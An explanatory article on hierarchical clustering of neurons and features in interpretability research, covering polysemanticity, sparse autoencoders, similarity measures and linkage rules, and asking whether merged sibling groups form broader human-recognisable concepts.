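# Hierarchical clustering of neurons and whether merged groups form broader concepts

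## Neurons, concepts and trees of groups

Hierarchical clustering sorts neurons, the internal units of a trained neural network, into nested groups. It starts with single neurons or small groups and repeatedly merges the two most similar until all of them form a single tree. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and how they compute it, hope that the branches mean something to people. If one group of neurons is active on the word "Monday" and another on "Tuesday", the group that contains both might stand for "weekday". Nobody has settled how often this happens, or whether it happens more often than when groups are merged without using the tree.

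### Neurons and layers

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per input, its activation. To get that number the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by weights (numbers that training has set), adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

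$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\; b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, a'_j\Big)$$

Here $a'_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two neurons and $b_i$ is a constant.

Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each neuron (a "channel") produces a grid of numbers. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) averaged each grid to get one number per neuron for each image.

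Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token by itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the MLP as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the vector that represents the token at that point, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The neurons are the entries of the middle vector, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. Single neurons are real units of the computation because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The entries of $h$ are not, because one could rotate its axes and keep the same computation. Even a small model such as Google's Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons in its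 MLPs, by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Sometimes this works very well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles. They supported this claim with seven kinds of evidence. For the last, they set a curve detector's weights by hand and got nearly the same behaviour.

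The same network also has a neuron that is active on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle feature the three share. A neuron that responds to several things people regard as unrelated is called *polysemantic*. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. O'Mahony and colleagues found some degree of mixing in most of the neurons they examined in a late layer of Inception V3, another image network. Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation harder to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds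 another with five meanings, the single weight between them carries 25 possible connections.

A neuron can have several triggers without being polysemantic. InceptionV1, for example, has a dog-head neuron that is active whether the dog faces left or right. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for neurons with *unrelated* triggers and uses an older term, "multifaceted", for neurons with many different triggers in general. Distinguishing the dog-head neuron from the cat-and-car neuron therefore depends on a human judgement about which triggers are related. Every merge in a tree requires the same judgement, because a merged group nearly always has several triggers that may or may not belong together.

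The opposite problem is that one concept can be spread across many neurons. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1, but in the next layer the car signal was spread over a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a similar case in language models with the phrase "social security". Many neurons activate on the phrase, and each also activates on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. Because those other inputs differ from neuron to neuron, the phrase produces a stronger signal than they do when the next layer adds the activations together.

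The usual explanation for both problems is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, where it arises if each feature is rarely present. Barez and colleagues still class it, with good reason, as a hypothesis for large language models. Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally likely, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it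 fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B, even if the two are unrelated.

### Groups and features

If a single neuron is the wrong unit, one can study neurons in groups, or one can look for better units. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the best-known attempt at the latter. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a long list:

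$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $x$ holds the activations of a layer and $b$ is a constant. Each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so that most strengths are zero for any given input. The directions are called *features*. Here the word covers any direction that such a method finds, though some writers reserve it for directions that match a human concept. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. Most of the features they looked at were easier to describe than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the older image network, where it split some polysemantic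 neurons into cleaner parts and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

Researchers still disagree about whether SAE features are the right units. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate (10 to 50% of all features in a badly tuned SAE), features that duplicate each other, and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, add that SAE features often do poorly when researchers alter them and observe what the model then writes. Their own method factorises MLP activations into sparse combinations of neurons that tend to be active together, so each feature is also a group of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for trying plain neurons properly before giving up on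 them, but concedes that an explanation in terms of neurons has too many parts for a person to read. It proposes clustering the neurons in a principled way to fix this. The leaves of a tree may therefore be neurons, groups of neurons or SAE features, depending on the paper.

### A concept as a set of inputs

To ask whether a merged group stands for a broader concept, one needs a definition of "concept" that one can check. The working definition here comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*: a concept is a set of inputs. The human concept "dog" is the set of all dog pictures in the data. A neuron has a set too, its *activating set*:

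$$N_i = \{x : a_i(x) > 0\}$$

Interpreting the neuron then means finding a human set that overlaps well with $N_i$. This definition matches what researchers do, since they label neurons and features by looking at examples. It also implies that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. The cat-and-car set is a valid set, but English has no word for it. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata, one of the *Zoom In* team, who argued in 2026 that neurons that look polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern.

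A set leaves out how active a neuron is, so a barely active neuron counts the same as a strongly active one unless one moves the threshold, which changes the set. (O'Mahony and colleagues used only the 100 images with the highest activation.) A set also depends on which inputs someone tried. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, a rule meant to describe the tokens that activate an SAE feature for the letter "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but on the model's whole vocabulary it scored 0.55 on F1, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect.

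A more serious problem is that the definition leaves out what the network does with a neuron. As Olah and colleagues point out, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be active on nearly the same pictures and still be different things. Barez and colleagues therefore define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a human name, and they want evidence that changing the neuron or feature changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. An older philosophical objection is that a concept exists apart from its instances and no list of them can replace it. For trees, the practical difficulty is that the union of any two sets is also a set, so by the definition alone every merge yields a "concept", including a merge of apples with HTTP requests. The condition that a person can recognise the concept has to be added to the definition.

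### A tree of groups

In an invented example, five groups of neurons are each active on one word: "Monday", "Tuesday", "January", "February" and "Python". These groups are the *leaves* of the tree. By some measure of distance between groups, the two days are closest together, at a distance of 1, so they merge first. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are now *sibling groups*, and the merged group is their *parent*. The two months merge at 1.5. The pair of days and the pair of months merge at 4, into a group that could be called calendar words, and "Python" joins at 9. The last group, which contains everything, is the *root*. A *dendrogram* is a drawing of these merges in which the height of each join shows its distance. *Cutting* the dendrogram at some height gives a flat list of groups. A cut at 2 gives days, months and Python, while a cut at 5 gives calendar words and Python.

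The clusters found can depend on the height at which the tree is cut. O'Mahony and colleagues applied this method to the top images of single neurons, rather than to the neurons themselves. One neuron was active on underwater scenes. At their standard cut, its images formed two clusters, one of coral and similar scenes and the other of scuba divers. At a higher cut, these two clusters merged.

Merging $n$ leaves pairwise into a single tree takes $n-1$ merges, so a full tree over the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B would have 239,615 parent groups. Each neuron would have exactly one parent at each level, which is a strong assumption about concepts. For example, "orange" is both a fruit and a colour, but a tree can place it under only one of them. *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations* (2024), a theoretical work, defines a concept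 hierarchy so that two different concepts on the same level never share a child. It calls the result "a drastic simplification of any real concept hierarchy". Zhang and colleagues instead use a lattice, in which a node can have several parents.

### Two things called hierarchy

"Hierarchy" has two meanings in this literature, and both are drawn as trees. The weekday question is about the first, a taxonomy, in which the parent covers its children. Every Monday is a weekday, so the set for "Monday" lies inside the set for "weekday". The second is the order of layers, in which the network computes later neurons from earlier ones. The car detector in InceptionV1, for example, takes input from window neurons at the top of its field of view and from wheel neurons at the bottom. A wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car. *NeurFlow* (2025) presents a "hierarchical tree" of neuron groups in this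 second sense, with edges that show how much a child group contributes to its parent.

A merged group of neurons can match a broader concept. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and it then feeds both into a neuron that is active for either. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". The network itself has built the broader concept from the narrower ones, and a single neuron represents it. Clustering the neurons of a single layer does not guarantee this. The parent group is just the set of its members, and perhaps no later neuron combines them.

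### Three claims

The weakest claim is that a tree exists. This is true of any network, because clustering software returns a tree for any table of distances, even a table of random numbers.

A stronger claim is that the groups in the tree are coherent, meaning that a person who sees a group's activating set finds a common theme. O'Mahony and colleagues have some evidence that their clusters of images are coherent. They turned each cluster into a direction and showed eight people sets of images that scored highest along these directions, each with one image from elsewhere mixed in. All eight people spotted the added image every time, but the test was small, and three of them were experts in the field. The test is also weak evidence about merges, because coherent children can have an incoherent parent. For example, another neuron in the same work is polysemantic because it is active on two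 coherent clusters, apples and sports scenes, that have no common theme.

The disputed claim is the strongest one, that merging sibling groups gives a broader concept that a person can recognise. It must do so more often than an *arbitrary union*, a merge of groups chosen without regard to the tree, because people are good at finding labels even for things that have little in common. Someone shown apples and football pitches will eventually suggest "green things" or "things one finds outdoors", and labels that loose are little evidence for the tree. Shafran and colleagues report that when they applied their factorisation a second time, to its own features, features for JavaScript and Python combined into one for programming. This is the kind of result we would expect if the claim were true, but it supports the claim only to the extent that pairs of features from the same layer, chosen without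 regard to similarity, are harder to name.

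## Measuring which neurons belong together

A clustering program starts from a table of distances between every pair of neurons, and the choice of distance largely determines the tree. Two neurons can count as similar if their activations rise and fall together, if they are active on the same inputs, if they have similar weights, if they affect the output in similar ways, or if someone would describe them in similar words. These measures often give different results, so two neurons can be siblings in one tree and far apart in another.

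### Correlated activations

The commonest measure is the Pearson correlation between the activations of two neurons. Over $K$ inputs it is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k}\big(a_i(x_k)-\bar a_i\big)\big(a_j(x_k)-\bar a_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \big(a_i(x_k)-\bar a_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k \big(a_j(x_k)-\bar a_j\big)^2}}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average activation of neuron $i$. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The usual way to turn it into a distance is $d_{ij} = 1-\rho_{ij}$.

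Take six invented neurons, each named after the word on which it is most active. Monday and Tuesday correlate at 0.8, Saturday and Sunday at 0.7, and Python and JavaScript at 0.9. Monday and Tuesday each correlate with Saturday at 0.5 and with Sunday at 0.3. Any day correlates with any programming language at 0.05. The distances are then:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Saturday | Sunday | Python | JavaScript |
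|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Tuesday** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Saturday** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Sunday** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Python** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **JavaScript** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two languages are the closest pair, followed by the two working days and then the two weekend days. The four distances between a working day and a weekend day range from 0.5 to 0.7, so a linkage rule has to combine them into a single distance between the two pairs.

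(Strictly speaking, $1-\rho$ isn't a proper distance. If A correlates with B at 0.8 and B with C at 0.8, A and C may correlate at only 0.28. The direct distance from A to C is then 0.72, which is longer than the 0.4 it takes to go through B.)

Real correlations tend to be less clear-cut. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), neurons selective for the same semantic role (who did what to whom in a sentence) correlate at about 0.24 on average, and neurons selective for different roles at about 0.10. As distances these are 0.76 and 0.90, so many merges in a tree built from them would depend on small differences, some of them due to chance. A simple precaution is to cluster the neurons on half of the examples and then recompute the correlations on the other half with the groups held fixed, as *FlowGenesis* (2026) does on small networks.

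The distance measure can also treat negatively correlated neurons as either close together or far apart. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, used $1-|\rho|$, which puts two neurons with a correlation of −0.9 at a distance of 0.1, whereas $1-\rho$ puts them at 1.9. This suited their goal of finding neurons that carry the same information. By keeping one random neuron from each group, they could remove 85% of the neurons of the language model BERT with no loss of average accuracy on their tasks. The absolute value is a bad choice for finding concepts, because it would pair a neuron for "Monday" with a neuron that is active on everything except "Monday", and the activating set of the merged group would be every input.

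The most serious difficulty for the weekday question is deciding what counts as one input. Suppose one neuron is active only on the token "Monday" and another only on the token "Tuesday", each on 1% of tokens and always at the same strength. They are never active together, and their correlation is about −0.01. A similar neuron for "Python", also active on 1% of tokens, would have the same correlation with the "Monday" neuron, so token-level correlation can't distinguish another weekday from a programming language. The 0.8 in the invented example requires either neurons that also respond to each other's words or averaging activations over longer stretches of text, where mentions of Monday and Tuesday tend to occur together. But "Monday" and "meeting" also occur together, so averaging tends to group neurons by shared topic instead of similar meaning, and a merge of "Monday" with "meeting" has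 no obvious parent concept.

### Overlapping activating sets

If a concept is a set of inputs, the natural comparison between two neurons is the overlap of their activating sets. The Jaccard index divides the number of inputs that activate both neurons by the number that activate at least one:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}$$

The corresponding distance is $1-J_{ij}$. Image researchers call $J_{ij}$ "intersection over union". *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Network Dissection, an early labelling method, used it to compare the image regions where a neuron is active with regions that people had marked as, say, "dog". The neuron got the label if the overlap exceeded 0.04. A label can pass this threshold even if it fits only a small part of the neuron's activating set.

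The Jaccard index compares sets, so it ignores how strongly neurons activate. It is zero for any two neurons that are never active together, however related their meanings are. It is also low when one neuron's set is a small part of another's. For example, if the five weekdays are equally common, a neuron for "Monday" and a neuron for "weekday" have an index of only 0.2, even though the "weekday" neuron is active whenever the "Monday" neuron is.

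The index also does not correct for overlap that arises by chance. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half of all inputs will overlap on about a quarter of them, which gives an index of one third. Two neurons that are each active on 1% of inputs and share half of those inputs also score one third, although their overlap is about fifty times what chance would produce. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance when they counted how often pairs of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B mattered for the same prediction. Two neurons that matter on $n_i$ and $n_j$ out of $n$ prompts should both matter on about $n_i n_j / n$ of them by chance. They scored each pair by how many standard deviations the actual count lay above the expected one, and kept only pairs that scored at least 8 and coincided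 on at least five prompts. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most important neurons on more than 20% of prompts.

### Connecting weights

Weights make it possible to compare neurons without running the network on any data. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, explain why one can't group neurons by looking for many connections among them. Neurons in the same layer never connect to each other, so even two that do the same job have no direct link.

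Their solution was to group neurons that connect to the same *other* neurons. They recorded a link wherever the absolute value of a weight exceeded a threshold. They then fitted a statistical model in which all members of a group have the same probability of a link from each neuron in the layer below and to each neuron in the layer above. A simpler measure in the same spirit is the cosine similarity of weight vectors,

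$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

where $w_i$ lists all the weights into and out of neuron $i$. In an ordinary network this only works within a layer, because the weights of neurons in different layers attach to different things. Transformers are more convenient, since every MLP reads from and adds to the same running vector $h$.

Weights show what a neuron could respond to, but not how it responds to real inputs. Two neurons with quite different weights can behave alike if the earlier neurons that feed into them are correlated. Because the 2017 method uses absolute values, it also treats a connection that excites a neuron the same as one that suppresses it. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) cite experiments in which even very sparse connections between groups did not guarantee that the groups processed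 separate information. They compare neurons by function instead.

### Effects on the output

Function has two sides, which Lange and colleagues call "upstream" and "downstream". An upstream measure compares what makes two neurons active, as correlation does. A downstream measure compares what the two neurons do to the rest of the network. One of theirs uses derivatives to ask how the network's final layer $y$ would change if one nudged each neuron:

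$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}(x_k)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}(x_k)\right|$$

The score is high if nudging one neuron consistently pushes the outputs in the same direction as nudging the other, or in exactly the opposite direction, since the absolute value again discards the sign. Another of their scores, $\frac{1}{K}\big|\sum_k \partial^2 L/\partial a_i\,\partial a_j\big|$, where $L$ is the network's loss on input $x_k$, measures how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation.

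They trained many small fully connected networks, computed upstream and downstream similarities within each hidden layer, and clustered the neurons under each measure. Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about the groups, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a network has one true tree. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the same split turns up in language models. *ADAG* (2026), which groups features automatically in maps of how a model reaches a prediction, reports that features with similar inputs often have *opposite* effects on the output. Its similarity score therefore takes the harmonic mean of the two kinds of similarity, with negative values set to zero:

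$$s = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}}$$

An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 give a score of 0.18, where a plain average would give 0.5. If the neurons have opposing effects on the output, the score is zero.

Shilov and colleagues estimate the effect of a neuron on a single prediction as

$$\left|\,a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial a_i}\,\right|$$

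where $\hat y$ is the token that the model considers most likely. This is an approximation to what would happen if one switched the neuron off. It works reasonably well on arithmetic, where the 40 highest-ranked neurons included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that earlier work had found by a more laborious method.

Comparing neurons by switching them off one at a time can mislead, because other neurons in the network can do the same job. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing all six changes the probability of the model's preferred next word by an average of 0.42, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged.

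Groups with a shared effect needn't match categories that people already use. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked with much larger components of Llama 2 models and used pruning (removing weights) to estimate which components mattered for which datasets. They then grouped the skills that depend on the same components. These groups did not match standard cognitive categories such as memory or language, whichever way they pruned the models.

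### Descriptions in words

Another method is to label each neuron with a text description and compare the descriptions. A language model turns each description into a vector $e_i$, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is then $\cos(e_i, e_j)$.

The quality of the result depends on the labels. For image networks, Bai and colleagues collect the images and image crops that activate a neuron most. One model captions them, and a second condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten new pictures for each candidate. Bai and colleagues choose the description whose pictures activate the neuron most, with some weight on how closely they resemble the original images. Testing with new pictures can expose a label that only fits a coincidence in the original images. But a label based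 on the strongest activations gives little information about the weaker ones, and a single phrase describes a polysemantic neuron poorly.

A worse defect is that this measure is circular when used to test whether sibling groups have a recognisable parent. The model that produces the embeddings has learned from human text that Monday and Tuesday are both weekdays, so it would place two neurons with those labels close together even if they were unrelated in the network under study. A neat tree of descriptions is therefore evidence about English vocabulary rather than about the network. Descriptions are better used to judge a tree built from other evidence.

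### A profile of inputs and outputs

An early attempt to use both sides of a neuron's function in a tree came from Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*. The method describes each hidden unit $k$ by a list of correlations, one with every input dimension $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and one with every output dimension $y_1,\dots,y_N$:

$$v_k = \big[\rho(x_1,a_k),\dots,\rho(x_M,a_k),\;\rho(a_k,y_1),\dots,\rho(a_k,y_N)\big]$$

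In a network that reads 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits and has ten outputs, this gives each unit a profile of 206 numbers. Profiles have the same entries in every layer, so one can directly compare the profiles of units in different layers, but not their weights in such a network.

Watanabe treated two units as having the same role if their profiles were equal or exact opposites. The method therefore repeatedly picks a unit at random and flips the sign of its profile if that makes it more similar to the rest. It then merges units step by step using Ward's method, a linkage rule that defines the dissimilarity between two single units as half the squared distance between their profiles. Each group's average profile describes its role.

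On the digits, one of the four broadest groups correlated positively with the outputs "2" and "6" and negatively with "0", "4" and "9". It split into three smaller groups: one that mainly affected "5" and "6", one that mainly affected "2", and one that counted against "4" and "9". One can describe the parent group's role in terms of pixels and digits, but it is hard to see as a broader concept that a person would recognise. Lower down, one parent had a child with almost the same profile and another child only weakly correlated with any output, so that merge added almost nothing.

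A second network, which predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot, shows more clearly why both halves of the profile matter. Its three main groups had similar correlations with the outputs but relied on different months of past prices. Clustering by output correlations alone could easily have merged them.

Watanabe concedes that the method doesn't determine which measure of similarity is best, because nobody has a mathematical definition of interpretability. The profile has 196 entries for inputs and only ten for outputs, so differences in input will usually dominate the distance unless one reweights it. Correlations with single pixels are informative only when each pixel has a fairly stable meaning, as in pictures of centred digits. A neuron that detects dogs anywhere in a photograph may have almost no correlation with any particular pixel.

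### Neurons in different layers

Concepts may well be spread over several layers, so a tree built from one layer can miss related neurons in other layers. But comparing neurons across layers creates three further difficulties.

Typical activation sizes can differ greatly between layers. This affects covariance and raw distances between activations, but not correlation, which divides by each neuron's spread. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for groups across all layers of three Qwen2.5 models and first rescaled every neuron by its own mean and standard deviation. They then averaged the absolute values over each text, so an activation far below a neuron's mean counts the same as one equally far above it. Shilov and colleagues avoided comparing sizes between layers by keeping the five most important neurons in each layer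 for every prompt.

Even after rescaling, a neuron in an early layer will correlate with a later neuron it drives, although the two do different jobs. A tree built on correlation could therefore group InceptionV1's wheel and car detectors as siblings, as if part and whole were two kinds of the same thing. Correlation is symmetric and can't distinguish a pair in which one neuron drives the other from a pair that responds separately to the same thing. Distinguishing them requires examining the weights or intervening on the neurons.

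The groups may also just reproduce the layers. Dalvi and colleagues pooled the neurons from all layers of BERT before clustering, and did the same for another model, XLNet, so the procedure didn't favour grouping neurons from the same layer. Even so, about 95% of the resulting groups contained only neurons from a single layer or adjacent layers. Their "neurons" are the entries of the vector that each layer passes to the next (9,984 in total in BERT). Each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers hold partly the same numbers, which makes the result less surprising. Merging two near-copies may produce a coherent group, but that group represents the same concept rather than a broader one.

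### Adding a layer term: NeuroCogMap

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, build the layers into the measure itself. They cluster SAE features instead of neurons, on the grounds that neurons are too often polysemantic. For their main model, Gemma2-2B, they start with 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. They record each feature's average activation on every sentence of the answers in a large collection of test questions, and discard features that are rarely active, nearly constant or active on almost everything. After compressing the remaining activation profiles, they assign each feature $j$ to the group $p$ with the lowest cost:

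$$\text{cost}(j,p) = 1-\cos(z_j,\mu_p) + \lambda \sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell-\ell_j|$$

Here $z_j$ is the compressed profile of the feature, $\mu_p$ is the average profile of the group, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the group's features that are in layer $\ell$. The sum is therefore the average number of layers between the feature and the group's current members. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an average gap of ten layers has the same effect as a drop of 0.1 in cosine similarity. Groups can still span many layers if their members are similar enough to offset the distance.

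The term makes groups follow the layers more closely, so it can't correct the tendency that Dalvi and colleagues observed. It does prevent neurons in distant layers from being grouped because of a slight resemblance. The value of $\lambda$ is a judgement call. Sun and colleagues checked the stability of their groups in 16 settings, which varied the compression and the number of clustering rounds but not $\lambda$.

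The researchers tried between 10 and 300 groups and settled on 270, which had the best combined score for cluster quality, quality of descriptions and lack of redundancy. To test whether the groups were coherent, they compared the embeddings of the ten texts that most activated each group. The average similarity was 0.638 within groups and 0.433 between groups. Some of this difference could come from the test questions, since questions from the same dataset tend to resemble each other in topic and format. Stronger evidence comes from 40 held-out datasets, where descriptions of the groups predicted which groups would be most active better than descriptions of random clusters or a version based on neurons did.

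Sun and colleagues record causal links between groups in a separate table from the similarity of activations. For a feature $f$ in an earlier layer and a feature $g$ in a later one, they take the cosine similarity between the direction that $f$ writes into the running vector and the direction that $g$ reads from it. They average this over all such pairs of features to get a directed link from one group to another. This separation is sensible because a strong link between two groups is then no reason to merge them, although features that drive each other can still have a high similarity score.

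NeuroCogMap provides little evidence about whether features for individual weekdays, such as Monday and Tuesday, group together. Its screening in Gemma2-2B keeps only features that are active on more than 3% of sentences, and a feature for a single weekday would probably fail. The resulting groups have broad labels, such as "Contradiction Analysis" and "Key-Concept Retrieval", and form a flat list. The project also has a four-level hierarchy that runs from perception to application, but the researchers defined the levels in advance and assigned capabilities to them, rather than deriving them by merging sibling groups.

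## Building the tree and choosing where to cut it

Once the distance table exists, the usual way to build a tree is *agglomerative* clustering, which works upwards from the leaves. Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*, give the general procedure:

1. Put each of the $n$ neurons in a group of its own.
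2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them.
3. Merge them and record that distance as the height of the merge.
4. Work out the distance from the new group to every other group.
5. Repeat from step 2 until only one group is left.

The table gives distances between single neurons only, so step 4 needs a linkage rule.

### Four linkage rules

Single linkage takes the closest pair of neurons from the two groups, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs:

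$$d_{\text{single}}(U,V)=\min_{u\in U,\,v\in V} d_{uv}\qquad d_{\text{complete}}(U,V)=\max_{u\in U,\,v\in V} d_{uv}\qquad d_{\text{average}}(U,V)=\frac{1}{|U||V|}\sum_{u\in U,\,v\in V} d_{uv}$$

Ward's method, which Watanabe used on correlation profiles, compares the averages of the groups instead. It measures the spread of a group by adding up the squared distances of its members from their average, and it merges the two groups that increase the total spread least. The increase is

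$$\Delta(U,V)=\frac{|U||V|}{|U|+|V|}\,\lVert \bar v_U-\bar v_V\rVert^2$$

where $\bar v_U$ is the average vector of group $U$. As *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) points out, the first three rules work with any distance, but Ward's method needs squared distances and is closely tied to ordinary Euclidean geometry. It therefore suits the Jaccard distance badly. Correlation is easier to handle. If one shifts each neuron's activations to a mean of zero and scales the list to length 1, half the squared distance between two neurons is exactly $1-\rho$.

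On the six invented neurons from the previous section, the four rules give these heights:

| Merge | Single | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python + JavaScript | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Monday + Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Saturday + Sunday | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| working days + weekend days | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| all days + languages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.98 |

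The tree has the same shape every time, and only the heights of the upper merges differ. The last merge is somewhat suspect, because days and languages are almost uncorrelated and the algorithm joins them only because it has to end in one root.

With less tidy data, different linkage rules can give different trees. Suppose the neurons "Monday", "meeting", "office" and "printer" form a chain, with distances of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 between neighbours, about 0.6 between neurons two steps apart, and 0.9 between the ends. Single linkage joins all four by a height of 0.32, although "Monday" and "printer" are barely related. Complete linkage makes two pairs and doesn't join them until 0.9. Single linkage is a poor choice for finding concepts because text is full of such chains of association.

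Ward's method also has a bias, because its formula depends on group size. Merging two groups of 100 neurons whose averages are 0.1 apart increases the within-group sum of squares by 0.5, the same as merging two single neurons that are 1 apart. Large groups that are nearly the same can therefore stay separate while unrelated leftover neurons pair up.

Programs rarely return to the individual neurons at step 4. For most linkages they can use an update formula that Lance and Williams published in the 1960s, which needs only the distances between the groups before the merge:

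$$d(Z,U\cup V)=\alpha_U\, d(Z,U)+\alpha_V\, d(Z,V)+\beta\, d(U,V)+\gamma\,\big|d(Z,U)-d(Z,V)\big|$$

For single linkage, $\alpha_U=\alpha_V=\tfrac12$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=-\tfrac12$. The pair of working days is 0.5 from Saturday and 0.7 from Sunday, so its distance to the weekend pair is $0.25+0.35-0.1=0.5$. Changing $\gamma$ to $+\tfrac12$ gives complete linkage, and the distance becomes 0.7. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) counts about 20 algorithms that fit the formula or an extension of it.

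Some of them produce trees that are hard to read. Centroid linkage uses the plain distance between the averages of two groups. If three neurons are all 1 apart, the first two merge at a height of 1, but their average is only 0.87 from the third, so the parent group sits lower than its child. Gagolewski and colleagues show two of these "inversions" in one small example. The four rules in the table never cause them. Ward heights still need care because common software packages implement the criterion differently, as Murtagh and Legendre (2011) note in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*. The version that Gagolewski and colleagues give produces heights exactly twice those in the table.

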